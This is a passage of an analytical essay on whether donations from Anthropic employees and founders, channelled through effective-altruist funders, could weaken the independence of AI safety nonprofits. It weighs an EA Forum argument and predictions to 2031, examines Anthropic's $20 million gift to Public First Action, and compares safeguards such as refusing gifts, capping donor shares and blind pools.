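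The number of effective altruists at Anthropic understates EA's influence, however, because the seven founders have pledged more than five times as much as the employees. At least two founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have signed the 10% pledge. The founders' opinions of a safety group may matter more than the average opinion of the other 5,300 employees.

### How donors could weaken criticism without asking for silence

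In March 2026, a writer on the EA Forum argued that this money could make the field less able to restrain Anthropic even if everyone involved meant well. The writer called the problem a "Moloch", Scott Alexander's name for a trap that makes everyone worse off although nobody wants it. The argument has several links:

1. EA's followers concluded that AI safety was among the world's most important problems.
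2. That conclusion drew many of them into AI companies, some of which became enormously valuable.
3. Employees who became rich are now giving their money back through charities and advisers that EA built.
4. Some of the recipients evaluate or oversee the companies that made the donors rich.
5. Donors will naturally favor work that suits the company, such as tests that feed into its scaling policy or research that improves its models.
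6. Groups that want Anthropic to slow down, stop or submit to outside authority will get less.

This is the selection explanation applied to a new set of donors. Nobody has to threaten a critic, and the effect would leave few traces. The writer compared it to a drug company paying the institute that tests its drugs. The researchers may be honest and the drugs may work, but the institute has become less able to report when a drug fails.

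Anthropic's new wealth may threaten critics' independence more in AI safety than in EA's other causes. A malaria charity can count the nets it hands out and estimate how many lives they save, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety group prevented, so donors rely on experts to judge which work is good. Many of those experts work at the labs or at groups that the same donors support.

Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky acknowledged on LessWrong that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that counts on gifts of Anthropic shares would arguably have a financial interest in the company, even if it received no money from the company itself.

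The writer thought the argument was weakest where it moved from many people's preferences to control over a field, since a community may simply be paying for work it believes in. Anthropic's employees also disagree with one another. Some may dislike its decision to drop the promise to pause, and a few might fund groups like PauseAI. Governments in Britain, the United States and Europe have begun paying for their own AI safety work, and foundations outside EA have entered the field. The writer also admitted not knowing what safeguards the grantmakers already had.

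One reader responded that hiring mattered more than any later shift in employees' views, because Anthropic had attracted people who already believed in its approach. Another rejected the idea of a trap, arguing that nobody was forcing Anthropic to make things worse and that calling it trapped excused the company too easily.

Another objection is that new money for evaluators doesn't take any away from campaigners. If Anthropic's employees paid for all the testing and technical research, donors without ties to the company could move their own money to its opponents, who might end up better funded than before. That would require enough donors who have no stake in Anthropic and want more opposition to it. Dustin Moskovitz no longer owns his Anthropic shares personally, but he and his wife moved them to a nonprofit that would have more to give if the share price rose.

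### Could anyone check the predictions?

The writer offered predictions for the next five years, which means by March 2031. If the argument is right:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of safety nonprofits' funding.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

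A small share of the money pledged at Anthropic would be enough to reach the 40% threshold. Suppose other donors give safety groups $1 billion a year, about what Coefficient expected to direct from Good Ventures to AI grants in 2026. Anthropic's people would then supply 40% of the total by giving $670 million. The founders' and employees' pledges and the matching gifts are worth about $179 billion at the offering price. If 5% of that were paid out each year, about 7% of the payments would have to go to safety groups to reach $670 million.

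The percentage would be hard to check. The writer had no reliable current figure, and donor-advised funds can hide where a gift came from. It is also unclear how to count grants from Moskovitz and his wife, now that a nonprofit holds their Anthropic shares. If all their grants count as money from those shares, the threshold may already be close, but counting none could leave out some money that does come from the shares.

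The prediction about binding limits is the most practical to test. American nonprofits report their revenue in public tax filings, so someone could list the groups now, sort them by what they have already recommended, and compare their revenue growth in 2031. Someone who waited until then to sort them might be tempted to classify the poorer groups as the bolder ones.

METR's budget will also be public, but which evaluators count as "Anthropic-aligned" is a matter of opinion. Some people might include METR itself, because six of its staff work in Anthropic's offices.

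The writer promised to concede if more than half the field's money came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic. This test overlaps with the writer's test for being right. If 45% of the money came from Anthropic shares and 55% from outside the industry, the funding figures would count both for and against the writer. Even if more than 40% of the money came from Anthropic shares, that wouldn't show that the funded groups criticized Anthropic any less.

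### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

Anthropic has already given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors binding rules. Anthropic (2026) announced the gift on 12 February and described the group as a new organization, led by Republican and Democratic strategists, that would educate the public about AI and promote safeguards. Public First Action is a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work, as long as elections aren't its main activity.

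The announcement listed four aims that the group would pursue:

- requiring companies to be more open about how they manage their models' risks
- creating strong federal rules, and protecting state laws until Congress passes something stronger
- restricting exports of AI chips
- regulating the nearest dangers, AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic wrote that these policies meant "*more* scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", which is fair for the first two. The gift counts against a simple version of the EA Forum argument, in which none of Anthropic's money goes to anyone who wants binding rules. It fits a narrower version well, because Anthropic chose a group whose aims matched its own, and none of the four policies includes a pause in training.

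Most journalists assumed the money would help elect candidates who favored AI safeguards. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions.

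Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier stories. Transformer said the mistake had probably helped Public First Action by making it look like a match for Leading the Future, a rival political operation whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future had disclosed $50 million in donations, while the political committees linked to Public First Action had spent $3.48 million.

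The restriction may still allow some political advertisements. Public First Action ran one that praised a New Jersey congressman and asked voters to phone him about AI safeguards. It may count as education because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

The group also depends heavily on Anthropic for money. Its leader, Brad Carson, said in February that it had raised nearly $50 million, which would make Anthropic's share about 40%. In April a spokesperson would not tell Transformer whether that total included the political committees, or how much of the money the group could spend on elections.

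This was evasive about money, but it doesn't show that Public First Action would go easy on its donor. Its independence would be tested more directly if Anthropic lobbied against a safeguard the group supports, as Anthropic did with parts of SB 1047. Public First Action would then have to choose between criticizing its largest known donor by name and arguing for the safeguard without saying who opposed it.

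### Ways to protect critics

The simplest protection is to refuse the money. METR does so, and so does the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which turns down money from both AI developers and their employees. Encode accepts gifts from labs' ordinary employees but not from executives. Epoch AI accepts money from the labs themselves. Transformer found in March that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from lab employees. They may have unpublished rules, but donors and readers can't check those.

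A group that refuses gifts from Anthropic employees can still receive their money through another funder. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. If Anthropic employees gave to Coefficient, some of their money could pay for Transformer's reporting on Anthropic, even though Tarbell would have refused the same gift if they had offered it directly. To prevent this, a group would have to ask its funders where their money comes from.

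A group can survive a donor's anger more easily if it caps the share of its budget that comes from any one source, as many of Coefficient's largest grantees already prefer to do. But the usual cap, applied to each donor separately, would do little to limit a group's dependence on a company with thousands of donors. If 200 Anthropic employees each gave 0.2% of a group's budget, they would supply 40% of it together, even though no single donor would matter. The group would have to count all the employees' gifts, along with the company's matching gifts, as coming from one source.

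In a blind pool, donors give to a common fund and an independent manager chooses the recipients without telling either side whose money went where. That way, an employee who disliked a report on Anthropic couldn't punish the group that wrote it. But everyone would know if most of the pool came from Anthropic, and a manager who wanted the donors to give again might avoid groups that criticize the company. A manager with a fixed term and several years of money already in hand would have less reason to do so.

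Blind pools also conflict with disclosure, which requires someone to know who paid. Transformer disclosed its links to Coefficient and Longview in its article on the coming donations. Its later story about the restriction on Anthropic's gift is better evidence of its independence than that disclosure.

The remaining option is to find money elsewhere. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million effort, in October 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That is about $100 million a year, divided among democracy, education, the humanities, labor and security, so groups that worry about extinction might get only a small part of it.

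Some of these foundations also have ties to Anthropic. Leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network wrote in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I.* (2024) that their organizations had bought shares in the company together with the Nathan Cummings Foundation. They said the investment suited their mission of earning a return while benefiting society. If the three funders still hold the shares, a group that sought their money to escape Anthropic's influence would again depend on donors who gain when Anthropic does well.

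Governments could fund safety groups instead, and they don't need Anthropic's share price to rise. But they have their own allies and opponents. The Trump White House has attacked both Anthropic and EA, so an American safety group that relied on federal grants might find it riskier to defend Anthropic than to criticize it.
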